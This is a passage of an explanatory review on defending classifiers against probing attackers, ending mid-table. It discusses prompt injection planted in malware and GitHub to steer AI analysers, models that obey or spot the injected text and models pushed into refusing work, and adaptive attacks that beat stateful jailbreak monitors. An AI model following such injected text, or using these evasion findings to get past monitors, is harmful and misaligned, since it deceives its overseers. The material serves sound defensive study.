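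The first part is the gain from files that would have been caught but now get through, and the second is the loss from files that would have gotten through but are now caught. If a file would certainly be caught, s = 0 and the attacker can't lose by trying. The more likely a file already is to get through, the more the attacker risks by adding anything conspicuous.

The web experiment by Khodayari and colleagues gives rough values for p and q. Overall, the 13 models obeyed the injected text in 1.6% of trials (p) and flagged it in about 16% (q). At those rates, adding the text helps the attacker only if the file would otherwise get through less than about 9% of the time. That limit is about 2% for the commercial models tested, which obeyed the text in 0.6% of trials and flagged it in 25.1%. It is about 47% for the smallest models, which obeyed the text almost as often as they flagged it.

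These figures are only an illustration, because the models were summarizing web pages, not deciding whether to block them. But they show why the same guess can be sensible against a weak reviewer and foolish against a strong one, and an attacker who has never tested the defense doesn't know which they face.

### When the text gives the file away

A guess about defenses can backfire, as it did with Skynet and Gaslight, where text meant to keep analysts away from the malware drew their attention to it. Check Point described Skynet as a rudimentary program whose injection was the feature that stood out. SentinelLABS called the injected messages Gaslight's most notable feature and named the malware after them. Spammers who padded their messages with random words had the same problem.

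Defenders can't block everything that contains such text, because people also write about prompt injection for honest reasons. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for typical phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after initial filtering were false positives. Many came from people discussing or testing defenses. Unit 42's article about injected text itself opens with a notice addressed to AI agents. The same words are much more suspicious inside a compiled program, where they rarely have an honest purpose.

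A model may detect an injection and still follow it, as Khodayari and colleagues saw six times. A warning in the model's answer is useful only if someone or something acts on it.

Text that makes the analyst stop may also be more likely to succeed than text that gives it orders. In the GitHub experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never followed an injected instruction, but it gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, compared with 6 when the hidden text was removed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer to 16 items with the hidden text and 4 without it. Many of these attacks apparently caused a refusal, though none was written to do so.

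The attackers behind Gaslight and the weapons text seem to have wanted that outcome. Whether it helps them depends on what the defender does next. If the system passes any file that the model won't analyze, a refusal works as well for the attacker as a clean verdict. If the system sends the file to a human analyst, the injected text has led to closer inspection.

### Treating the file as data

Security companies give similar advice about all these attempts. SentinelLABS recommends that anyone building an AI analysis tool treat the contents of a sample as hostile input and "never as instructions", and be ready to withhold some of it from the model. Unit 42 describes ways to mark untrusted text so that a model can tell it from its real instructions, and to train models to prioritize some instructions over others. It says these methods only partly reduce the risk and recommends adding more protections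 to the system around the model.

How a system prepares material for a model also affects how often the model obeys injected text. In the web experiment, models obeyed the injected text in 3.9% of trials when they received a page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received its HTML code. The HTML contains clues that some of the text is hidden, and converting the page to plain text removed those clues but kept the hidden text. However, the HTML pages were often too long for the model, and about a fifth of those trials ended in an error.

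On GitHub, removing all hidden comments stopped every attack that had succeeded in the replay. But two-thirds of the hidden text Nakibly and Babo found came from projects coordinating their own AI agents, and removing all of it would break those systems. They recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping text written by project members. An antivirus company can't make that distinction within a malware sample, since the attacker may have written all of it.

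They also recommend limiting what an agent can do if an injection succeeds. An agent that labels bug reports doesn't need passwords or permission to change code, and its verdict alone should never be enough to open a security gate. Skynet's author was counting on a system that relied on such a verdict alone.

Older detection methods remain useful because they do not interpret text as instructions. According to the analysis Schneier quoted, pattern matching and behavior monitoring still work on the spyware with the weapons text. Apple's built-in protection identifies Gaslight by a fingerprint of the exact file, so the 38 messages do not affect the check, although almost any change to the file would defeat it.

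## How can defenders make probing less informative?

A company that runs its defense on its own servers can't stop attackers from sending test messages, but it can control what they see in return, how long they wait for it and how many tests they get. Facebook's engineers built much of their defense around these choices. *Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes how the company checked 25 billion actions a day for phishing, spam and fake accounts.

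### Facebook's cycle

Stein and his co-authors divided the contest into four phases, after which the cycle starts again.

| Phase | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack is running and Facebook has not noticed it | Attacker |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed the attack and is preparing a response | Attacker |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker has not noticed | Facebook |
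| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it | Facebook |

Facebook counted Mutate as its own phase because the attack is not getting through during it, even though the attacker does most of the work in that phase. Attackers make money only in the first two phases, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen the other two until attacking was no longer profitable.

Suppose Facebook needs 8 hours to stop an attack, and the attacker needs 2 hours to notice and another 6 to find a way around the response. The attack then works half the time (8 hours out of every 16). If Facebook hides its response so well that the attacker takes two days to notice, the attack works only 13% of the time (8 hours out of every 62), even though the classifier is no better.

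Speed also mattered more to Facebook than accuracy. Stein and colleagues preferred to act on an attack today with a 2% false-positive rate, when it affected 1,000 users, than tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it would affect 100,000. Their graph of one phishing attack shows the number of messages growing quickly as the phishers took over more accounts, until Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour.

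### Hiding the response

The Defense phase lasts until the attacker notices that something is wrong. Many attackers check for this with "canaries", test messages that show whether an attack still works. To counter this, Facebook let suspected phishers keep seeing the messages they had sent but hid them from everyone else, including the intended victims.

The best measurement of this kind of tactic comes from Instagram. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) studied companies that sold likes and followers. Customers handed over their passwords, and the companies used the accounts to follow other customers or strangers who might follow back. The researchers set a daily limit based on normal activity. For a tenth of accounts, Instagram immediately blocked follows above the limit. For another tenth, it let them through and removed them a day later.

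The companies reacted to blocking at once by cutting their follows to just below the limit, and they kept testing where it was. None of them reacted to the delayed removals in six weeks. They still didn't react when Instagram extended the delay to 90% of the accounts for about a week. When Instagram switched those accounts to blocking, the companies cut back again.

Instagram kept blocking likes and quietly removing follows for some months. All the companies eventually moved their likes to other networks, where Instagram did not block them. Two related companies moved their follows back to the network where Instagram was removing them.

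DeKoven and colleagues concluded that the companies were apparently unaware of the removals, but some may not have minded. A company that follows strangers needs each follow to last only until the stranger follows back, and these companies offered automatic unfollowing. Hublaagram, which also did not react, is slightly better evidence that companies were unaware, because it supplied its customers with followers directly. But it gave the follows away free and earned its money mainly from likes, so it may have had little reason to check on the follows.

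The drawback of the delay was that every fake follow stayed up for a day. Instagram could accept this because it could undo a follow. But a company can't take back a phishing message that someone has already acted on, or a dangerous answer that a chatbot's user has already read.

A defender who has to respond immediately can still reveal less. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, hiding a model's scores made copying it take 20 to 100 times as many queries. A defender can also withhold the reason for a decision. OpenAI lists some of the messages its users may see, including one that mentions "additional safety checks" and another that reads only "This content can't be shown". Under older wording, users learned that their conversations had several flags for possible cybersecurity or biological risk. The vaguer messages no longer name the subject that triggered them, but an attacker can still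 tell that this version of the request did not get through.

### The price of a probe

Limits on accounts and queries make probing more expensive without changing what each answer reveals. The cost to the attacker is roughly

cost = (probes needed ÷ probes per account before a ban) × price of an account

If an attacker needs 10,000 probes, gets banned after 50 on average and pays $5 per account, they need 200 accounts, which cost $1,000. Banning accounts after half as many probes doubles that cost.

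| Average probes before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost at $5 each | Cost at 30 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | $1,000 | $60 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $300 |
| 5 | 2,000 | $10,000 | $600 |

The $5 is invented, but 30 cents is close to a real price. Many services require a phone number for each new account, and the University of Cambridge tracks the cost of getting around this requirement on more than 500 platforms. The Jerusalem Post reported that a throwaway number typically costs less than 30 US cents. An account that also needs a paid subscription or an identity document would cost much more.

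The attacker's time may matter more than the money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches how an AI developer could measure that time. One team of testers tries to get past the safeguards without being banned. Each time the developer would have banned them, it adds hours to their score. A second team sets that number of hours by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer is hypothetical, so the paper gives a method but no measured times.

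Bans do little against an attacker who needs few probes. If one in 50 disguised messages gets through, a spammer will often find one before losing an account. Bans also don't affect an attacker with a private copy of the defense, like Skylight's copy of CylancePROTECT, who pays for the copy once and can run all 10,000 tests without opening an account.

Banning accounts after fewer blocked requests also bans more honest users. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000 legitimate requests, and someone sends 2,000 requests a year. If the errors are independent, a ban after 50 blocked requests will almost never affect this person, but a ban after 5 gives them about a 5% chance of losing their account within the year. The risk is higher for people such as security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

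Well-funded organizations can keep replacing banned accounts for a long time. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. They wanted to copy Claude's abilities rather than test its filters, but they faced the same limits as someone probing them. Resellers replaced each banned account with a new one, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. Anthropic responded with stricter checks on education, security research and startup accounts, which the resellers exploited most, and honest students and researchers now have to pass those checks too.

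### Recognizing a series of probes

An attacker with 200 accounts can look like 200 unrelated people, but the probes from those accounts tend to be small variations on the same message. A defender can look for that similarity.

Researchers first tried to detect probing in image classifiers, by comparing each new query with earlier ones from the same account. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that honest users also send similar images, such as stills from a security camera. It describes an alternative that flags accounts whose queries often leave the classifier almost undecided. But an attacker who can produce such queries is probably already close to succeeding.

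Language models make the comparison harder because people can express the same request in very different words. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups conversations by meaning across all users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a second language model reviews the whole group. They designed the monitor to catch people who split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks and spread them over many accounts.

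In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 66% of attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that looked at one conversation at a time. Both wrongly refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The extra review caused almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, so it may be smaller on a real service, where attacks are probably much rarer than in the simulation.

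Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The team used the weaknesses they found to improve the monitor. The monitor also turned out to catch ordinary jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a forbidden request past a chatbot's safeguards. The testers kept reusing variations of the same jailbreak after switching accounts, so a new account did not give them a fresh start.

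In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested this design against two automated attacks whose only feedback was whether each query was blocked. Against a classifier that judged every query separately, the attacks succeeded for 77% and 80% of the harmful requests. Grouping the queries cut these rates to 0% and 9%. Once the system had blocked a group, every further probe in it got the same answer, so the attacker learned nothing more.

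The researchers then adapted the attacks to the new defense, which raised the success rate to between 97% and 100%. The attack that reached 97% used the same text-comparison software as the defender. With different software, it still succeeded for 89% to 91% of requests, so keeping the software secret helped only slightly.

The grouping also wrongly blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the simpler classifier. An attacker could deliberately raise this rate. The researchers raised it by about five percentage points with 250 queries, or 0.1% of the traffic.

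Sabolić and colleagues tested their own versions of the defense, built from general-purpose models, and a company's specially trained system might do better. The grouping would still help against attackers who don't adapt, and adapting doesn't make the attacks cheap. The more demanding attack had a budget of 250,000 queries for each harmful request. At 50 probes per $5 account, using the full budget would take 5,000 accounts and cost $25,000. The other attack, with 9,600 queries, would cost less than $1,000.

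### Making each change expensive

Attackers who learn which features a defense checks still have to change those features in their attacks. Facebook tried to lengthen this step, the Mutate phase, by choosing features that were hard to change. Stein (2011) wrote in his slides for *Protecting the Graph*, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" When Facebook began filtering phishing messages by their text, the phishers added punctuation and images. When Facebook checked the network addresses the messages came from, the phishers had to route their attacks through hijacked computers around the world.

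Ten years later, Facebook was using features that attackers could hardly control. A spammer decides how many friend requests their own account sends, but not how many their friends' accounts send. In *Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) describe a system that draws more than 20,000 features for each account from the people, groups and devices connected to it. They estimate that the system reduced the share of abusive accounts on Facebook from 5.2% to 3.8%.

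Attackers had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier detection systems within hours, but the company had no such reports in more than two years of using this one. That record is encouraging, though it comes from Facebook itself, and the team's detailed measurements cover only a month. Gathering the features took 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, but removing so many abusive accounts saved more than that.

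Features like these are also hard for an honest user to check or correct, because they describe other people's behavior. In the month measured, the share of flagged accounts that were abusive was always at least 97% and often above 98%. But the system had led Facebook to disable hundreds of millions of accounts, and an error rate of 2% would mean two million mistakes for every 100 million.

Retraining a defense outdates what attackers have learned about it, as happened with spam filters. Facebook built its system so that engineers could load new models and features without restarting anything, which also shortened the Detect phase. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) proposes updating a language model's defense during the attack itself, each time a reworded prompt arrives. In tests on three language models, this method did significantly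 better than five existing defenses against five attacks that repeatedly reword a prompt. The paper acknowledges that learning from a stream of nearly identical prompts could fit the defense too closely to one attack.

### Choosing a classifier at random

A defender can also make answers harder to interpret by switching between classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li worked out when this helps a defender who has two classifiers and picks one at random for each input. In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker has seen unlimited examples of the defender's decisions and knows which types of classifier are in use. The attacker prepares an input that is certain to get past one of the two. If the defender uses the other one, the attack fails only if the two classifiers disagree about that input, which happens with probability Δ.

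If the defender uses the targeted classifier with probability p, the attack's chance of success is

p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ

A defender who randomizes between two classifiers does best by using each half the time, because the attacker will target whichever one is used more. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the fraction of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, randomizing reduces the attacker's success rate from 100% to 95%.

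Two good classifiers disagree even less, because both are usually right. If each is wrong on 2% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 4%, so the attack would work at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li saw the same effect in tests on Enron email. Randomizing made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the filters were trained on more mail and became more alike.

Their advice differs for indiscriminate attacks such as bulk spam, where the attacker does not tailor each message to a classifier. The defender should usually stick to the more accurate classifier, because switching reduces accuracy and gains little.

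The model also assumes that the attacker makes only one attempt and can't find an input that gets past both classifiers. If the defender picks a classifier again for each message, an attacker can resend a blocked one. In the 10% example, the attacker's chance of failure falls from 5% to 2.5% with a second attempt and to about 1.3% with a third. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomness can make a defense less secure than a fixed version of it. The paper advises avoiding randomness where possible in defenses meant to withstand attackers who know the internals.

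### What honest users and auditors lose

Facebook's treatment of suspected phishers would be cruel to someone it suspected by mistake. They would see their messages as sent, wait for replies and not know there was a decision to appeal. A vague refusal is better because the user at least knows that something happened, but it gives them little to argue against.

Hiding a response can also make it harder for the company to notice its own mistakes. The Instagram researchers watched for complaints from legitimate users and received only a handful. That is reasonable evidence that the blocking caused few errors, but weaker evidence that the delayed removals did, because many people would never notice that a follow had disappeared.

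Facebook explained its actions to people it believed were real users behaving badly, such as those who sent friend requests to strangers. Stein and colleagues report that educating these people had a substantial positive effect. But this approach requires the company to tell real users from attackers, and the real users it mistakes for attackers don't get an explanation, even though they need one most.

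A company can tell people that it has restricted them and how to contest the decision without revealing what triggered it. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that its safeguards may affect security professionals while the company adjusts its classifiers. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that "false triggers" were locking people out of the coding model. The same post quotes OpenAI's plan to notify users when it reroutes their requests and to link to a page where they can verify their identity. An attacker would learn from the notice that they had been detected, but not which behavior triggered the detection.

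Defenses against probing also hinder outside auditors, who work much as attackers do. To find out whether a filter treats two dialects differently, for example, an auditor has to send many pairs of nearly identical messages and compare the answers. A system that looks for probing may well flag these messages. Account limits restrict how many pairs the auditor can send, and random responses increase the number needed to be sure of a difference.

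Even Facebook found its own defenses hard to measure. Xu and colleagues explain that a new defense can look good in a small trial because it affects too few accounts for attackers to bother adapting, and then do worse after launch. Facebook sometimes left a random sample of suspected accounts alone for a while to see whether they were abusive, which let some abuse continue. An outside auditor can't run that test without the company's help.

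## Does secrecy protect a defense that can be attacked again and again?

Instagram's delayed removals seem to have worked because the companies selling followers did not know about them. Many computer security experts distrust any protection that depends on attackers not knowing how it works, which they call "security by obscurity". The objection goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military codes in 1883.

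### What Kerckhoffs asked for

In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a code that army commanders could use indefinitely. The second was that the system, by which he meant the code books, tables and machines, must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. The key, a short piece of information that the sender and recipient agree on in advance, still had to be secret. The third requirement was that people could remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked.

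He reasoned that an army that uses codes widely has to give code books to many people. Even if every soldier is loyal, the enemy may capture a book in any battle.

Codes could also be weaker than their owners believed. During a war between Russia and Turkey, the French war ministry received a coded telegram while the head of the code office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to read the telegram without it. The officer succeeded within a few hours. Kerckhoffs wrote that it was fortunate for the secret that the officer was the minister's son.

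Some experts of the time thought a weak code was good enough, because most orders matter for only three or four hours and an army can keep changing its key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for longer, such as a report from a besieged city, and that an enemy who has worked out one message can immediately read every other message sent with the same key. He thought it was essential to be able to change the key, but that an army would be wrong to count on doing so throughout a long campaign.

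*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) summarizes the principle as treating everything except the key as public knowledge. The designer has to assume that the enemy knows the method but does not have to publish it, as Petitcolas explains on his website, although people often take the principle to mean that designs should be public. A company can therefore follow the principle and keep its design secret, as long as the defense would still work if the design got out.

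### Why a classifier has no key

*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. People can easily use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks. If they choose keys at random, they can also calculate how long an attacker would need to guess one.

For example, a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker who tried a trillion every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. If someone steals the key, its owner can generate a new random key that will protect new messages just as well.

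Nobody can replace a classifier's weights like that, because a spam filter with random weights would not recognize spam. The weights have to come from real mail. If the owner retrains the filter on similar mail, the new weights will resemble the old ones, and many disguises that fooled the old filter will probably fool the new one. The owner also can't calculate how hard the weights are to guess, because an attacker already knows roughly what spam and ordinary mail look like.

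Even a key is easier to guess if its owner follows a pattern in choosing it. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives an example from Enigma, Germany's encryption machine in World War II. When the Germans set each day's code, they avoided substituting a letter for its neighbor in the alphabet, because they thought the enemy would try such easy substitutions early. The Allies discovered this rule and had far fewer combinations to test. A classifier's weights follow much stronger patterns than the German codes did.

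The owner of a classifier can change its threshold instantly, but only a few values are useful. Personal spam filters like Paul Graham's come closer to having a cryptographic key. Retraining a classifier or switching between several also makes some of what an attacker has learned out of date. But none of these measures lets the owner replace a compromised secret with an equally good one.

CITP points out that armies must sometimes rely on poor secrets. They can't encrypt a troopship, so they have to hide its route. Similarly, if attackers with full knowledge of a classifier's weights could get past it, and nobody knows how to build one that avoids this, hiding the weights may be worthwhile even though they are a poor secret.

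### The case for openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers can learn from decades of argument about secrecy in computer security. They concede that the idea of hiding a system's design to protect it is "in a technical sense correct". If the owner has already installed the best available protections, keeping them secret may make an attack harder, because the attacker must first learn how the system works.

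They object to relying on secrecy because an owner who treats it as the main protection may feel safe with a badly flawed system. They also argue that secrecy has tended to make systems weaker over time, since outsiders can't find the flaws or build on the design. They describe openness as a set of principles for deciding what to tell whom, and don't ask owners to reveal everything.

One of these principles is to state a system's assumptions. Security engineers write a "threat model", which sets out what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions. For example, a spam filter's threat model might include bulk senders who can't see the filter's decisions but exclude anyone who can test thousands of messages. If it turned out that senders could see the decisions, people who relied on the filter would know that its protection was no longer assured. Hall and colleagues think AI developers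 pay too little attention to stating what their systems do not protect against. A company could publish such a statement without revealing its model's weights.

They also want outsiders to look for flaws. Many software companies now pay people who report them, though in earlier decades companies were more likely to threaten researchers with legal action. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers face similar obstacles today. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage testing for flaws, and some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings.

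Hall and colleagues' main example of useful scrutiny is anonymized data. Companies such as AOL and Netflix released records about their users after removing the names, believing that this protected people's identities. Researchers and journalists identified some of the people anyway. They could discover the companies' mistake only because they had the data. Hall and colleagues credit these published attacks with making organizations more careful about releasing data.

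Openness can be gradual. Hall and colleagues describe a widespread view among security researchers that whoever finds a flaw should disclose it in stages, usually by telling the owner privately and then publishing after a delay that gives the owner time to repair it.

The argument that more people looking at a system will make it safer has a weak point. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, modeled a race between attackers and defenders to find flaws in software. The attackers win by finding any one flaw, but the defenders have to find them all. If each searcher has probability p of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of d defenders finds it is

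1 − (1 − p)^d

so each additional defender helps less than the one before.

Suppose a program has three flaws, and each person who searches it once has a 1% chance of finding any particular flaw. Ten attackers have a 26% chance of finding at least one flaw, while a hundred defenders have only a 25% chance of finding all three. In a more realistic version of the model, Härtig and colleagues found that even an unlimited number of defenders could not be sure of winning. The model leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw, such as how quickly users install the repair, so it can't show whether openness is better overall. But it suggests that a defender of a learned classifier should expect less from outside scrutiny, because the number of disguised inputs that get through may be enormous.

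Hall and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison with computer security doesn't always hold. Outsiders often can't judge a model without its training data, which may contain private or copyrighted material. And if developers publish the measure a system uses to make decisions, people may learn to game it, a problem the researchers say has no good equivalent in security. SpamAssassin's public rules gave spammers a list of things to avoid, whereas a good encryption method works just as well after it is published.

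### Two questions about disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to explain why soldiers and software experts disagree so sharply about secrecy. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) distinguishes four cases, based on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
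|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy achieves little | Open source: publish it |

An army gains little from publicly disclosing a weakness, because it knows who its soldiers are and can order them to repair it. Makers of widely used software gain more from disclosure, especially if attackers could find the flaw anyway. They can't warn all their users without attackers hearing too, and they can't order anyone to install a repair.

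By this reasoning, a filter that one company runs on its own servers is closer to the military case, because the company can repair it without telling anyone. A filter that thousands of organizations install is closer to information sharing, because those organizations need to know its weaknesses and spammers want the same information. Different facts about the same filter can also belong in different cases. Publishing its threat model might help the public a lot and attackers only a little, while publishing its exact weights might do the opposite.

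### The pit and the camera

In his 2001 draft, Swire used two imaginary defenses for a house to explain what makes secrecy work. One is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall knows where the pit is and can tell others. The other is a hidden camera, which can film the same trespassers many times without their noticing.

For any hidden defense, Swire asked whether attackers can try again, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they share what they learn. A hidden pit works well only against a first attempt, but its owner can make later attempts more like the first by digging several pits and moving them around. Giving each person a different key has a similar effect, because an attacker who steals one key still has to start from scratch against everyone else.

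Much of computer security involves attacks that take little effort and can be repeated. Swire wrote that the US military's computers faced more than 10,000 attacks a month. He expected secret traps to do little for firewalls, which control what enters a network, or for widely sold software, since attackers could keep trying and share online whatever worked. But he thought this knowledge often spread slowly in practice. Many attackers followed other people's instructions step by step and got stuck when a step failed.

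Dave Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, responded harshly to Swire's comparisons. In a message to a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) wrote that arguing from the physical world to computers "doesn't work at all". He objected to Swire's hypothetical program that would freeze permanently if a hacker tampered with it in the wrong place, which Swire thought would deter a hacker who had only one copy. Aitel did not explain the flaw, but one likely problem is that anyone with one copy of a program can make more. He also pointed out that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice when someone breaks into their computer. A company can therefore keep relying on a secret design long after attackers have it.

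Shostack (2004, *Swire on Disclosure*) liked the model but thought it was very hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, such as assuming that "that'll take them weeks to figure out". It is also hard to know how well attackers share information with one another. Swire agreed about the difficulty but replied that surveillance was the one clear case where secrecy mattered most.

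Swire's contrast seems to apply to machine-learned classifiers, though he was not writing about them. A blocking filter is like the pit because attackers can see when it stops them, while a silent monitor is like the camera because attackers can keep coming back without learning that it has detected them. The Instagram experiment fits this inference.

A spammer who discovers one thing a filter blocks still doesn't know what else it blocks, but needs only one way past it. Other spammers can then use the same method until the filter's owner changes what it blocks. Secrecy can therefore delay an attacker who can keep trying, but the defense also has to leave few ways through or keep changing.

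### When a monitor's findings become visible

A hidden monitor that leads to bans reveals its existence, because each ban shows an attacker that they were detected. Similarly, if the owner of a hidden camera publishes its pictures, trespassers learn that the camera exists and may be able to tell from the angle where it is.

The Allies faced this difficulty in World War II once they could read Enigma messages. If they learned that submarines were waiting for a convoy and changed its course, the Germans might realize that the Allies had broken their code. If they did nothing, people would die. Swire recounts how the Allies made up cover stories to explain how they had learned such things.

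British intelligence had used a similar trick in World War I. It decrypted a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico territory in the United States in return for an alliance. The British wanted the Americans to know about the offer but did not want the Germans to change their codes, so they made the leak look as if it came from inside the Mexican government. The telegram helped bring the United States into the war, and the British could go on reading German messages.

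A company can likewise act on a monitor's findings while revealing little about how the monitor reached them. Suppose an account has sent 100 messages before the company bans it, and only one of them triggered the monitor. The attacker can't tell from the ban which one it was. Identifying one message in 100 requires at least seven yes-or-no answers, which would take at least seven weeks if the company banned accounts only once a week. A filter that blocks messages would have shown the attacker immediately whether each one triggered it.

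A monitor that leads to visible bans is therefore somewhere between the camera and the pit. It is more like the pit if bans come quickly, if each account has done only a few things, or if many attackers share what they learn. Delaying bans slows down probing, as with the phishing detector described earlier, but gives attackers more time to do harm. If the company never acted on what the monitor found, attackers would learn nothing, but the monitor would protect no one. But some responses are invisible to attackers, such as repairing the weakness they were about to use.

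Secrecy is also hardest for outsiders to check when it covers surveillance. Swire thought there was a good security argument for keeping the details of surveillance secret, but that other reasons might still justify openness, such as making sure the people running it obey the law. He also warned that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to keep more secret than is good for society.

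### What happened after people disclosed software flaws

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra measured how attackers responded to two ways of disclosing software flaws. In full disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells everyone immediately. In limited disclosure, the finder first tells the software maker or security companies privately.

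The researchers used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms with intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of attack on a network. The alerts dated from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya, who summarized the paper for a university course. They combined the alerts with information about each flaw from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog. The researchers used three kinds of statistical model to compare how quickly attacks spread, when each firm was first attacked, and how many attacks there were.

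After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and hit more firms. Firms not yet targeted through the flaw were also more likely to face a first attempt on any given day. The total number of attacks was about the same. Full disclosure made a bigger difference when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of busy defenders.

An earlier version of the research, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), also covered 960 clients of a security company. It found that immediate disclosure led to attacks on slightly more firms but slightly fewer attacks overall. Both versions found that attacks came sooner with immediate disclosure, so that is the safest conclusion.

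Attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (LSE Business Review, 2016), Ransbotham and Mitra interpret this as a sign that firms had protected themselves faster, so attackers moved on to other flaws. They therefore do not conclude that limited disclosure was better.

Alerts measure harm imperfectly because they record attempts, many of which fail. Early attacks are more likely to hit unprotected firms, so the same number of attacks may do more damage if they come sooner. Detection systems may also have started detecting attacks earlier when the details were public, which would make the attacks seem to start earlier.

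Other studies disagree about how much disclosure helps defenders. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure made software makers release patches to fix flaws sooner. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks on a secret flaw increased slowly until someone published it, then fell rapidly. But when a software maker patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks jumped before gradually declining, apparently because the patch helped attackers find the flaw.

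The least encouraging evidence concerns the publication of working attack code, which helps attackers more than a description of a flaw does. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* used data from nearly 500 organizations on flaws published between 2017 and 2020. When someone released attack code first, organizations took about 10 days longer on average to fix the flaw. Exploited flaws with published code had nearly 15 times as much activity as those without it. Some of that difference may arise because people write code for the flaws that attackers already find most useful.

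### Why a learned model is harder to patch

In these studies, disclosure helps only if someone can repair the flaw. Härtig and colleagues assume that a software flaw has a location, such as a particular line of code. A programmer can often correct that line without changing what the program does for honest users, and the patch then protects everyone who installs it from attacks on that flaw.

A weakness in a learned model usually can't be traced to one place. It may come from thousands of weights that also help the model make correct decisions. The owner can quickly block one published disguise, as Cylance did, but similar ones may still work, and retraining the model to stop them may make it flag more legitimate inputs.

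Publishing a model's weakness may therefore help attackers as much as publishing a software flaw would, but help defenders less. The study of 960 firms compared ways of disclosing individual flaws, so it also provides little evidence about the effect of publishing a defense's whole design. An attacker with the full design could keep finding new weaknesses after the owner had repaired the known ones.

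If a model runs only on its owner's servers, a repair protects everyone immediately, whereas the maker of ordinary software may have to wait months for customers to install a patch. With staged disclosure, the model's owner would need only enough time to find and test a repair, though for a learned model that may be the slowest part.

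## What do experiments and formal models say about hiding a classifier?

Swire's model depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and both are hard to estimate. Researchers have measured how much it helps attackers of image classifiers. Others have built mathematical models of people who change their behavior to satisfy a classifier, and in some of those models, publishing the classifier is better than hiding it.

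### Knowing that a model has a defense

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied how much it helps an attacker to know whether an image classifier has any defense against altered pictures. The attacker changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice, to try to make the classifier mislabel it. They can't see or query the target, so they prepare the picture on a surrogate model and submit it once. They must choose between an ordinary surrogate and a defended one, such as a model trained to withstand altered pictures.

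Fenaux and colleagues ran nine published attacks on 181 models, 18 of which served as surrogates. The models came from two standard tests, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The table shows the average drop in the targets' accuracy that they reported, in percentage points.

| Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
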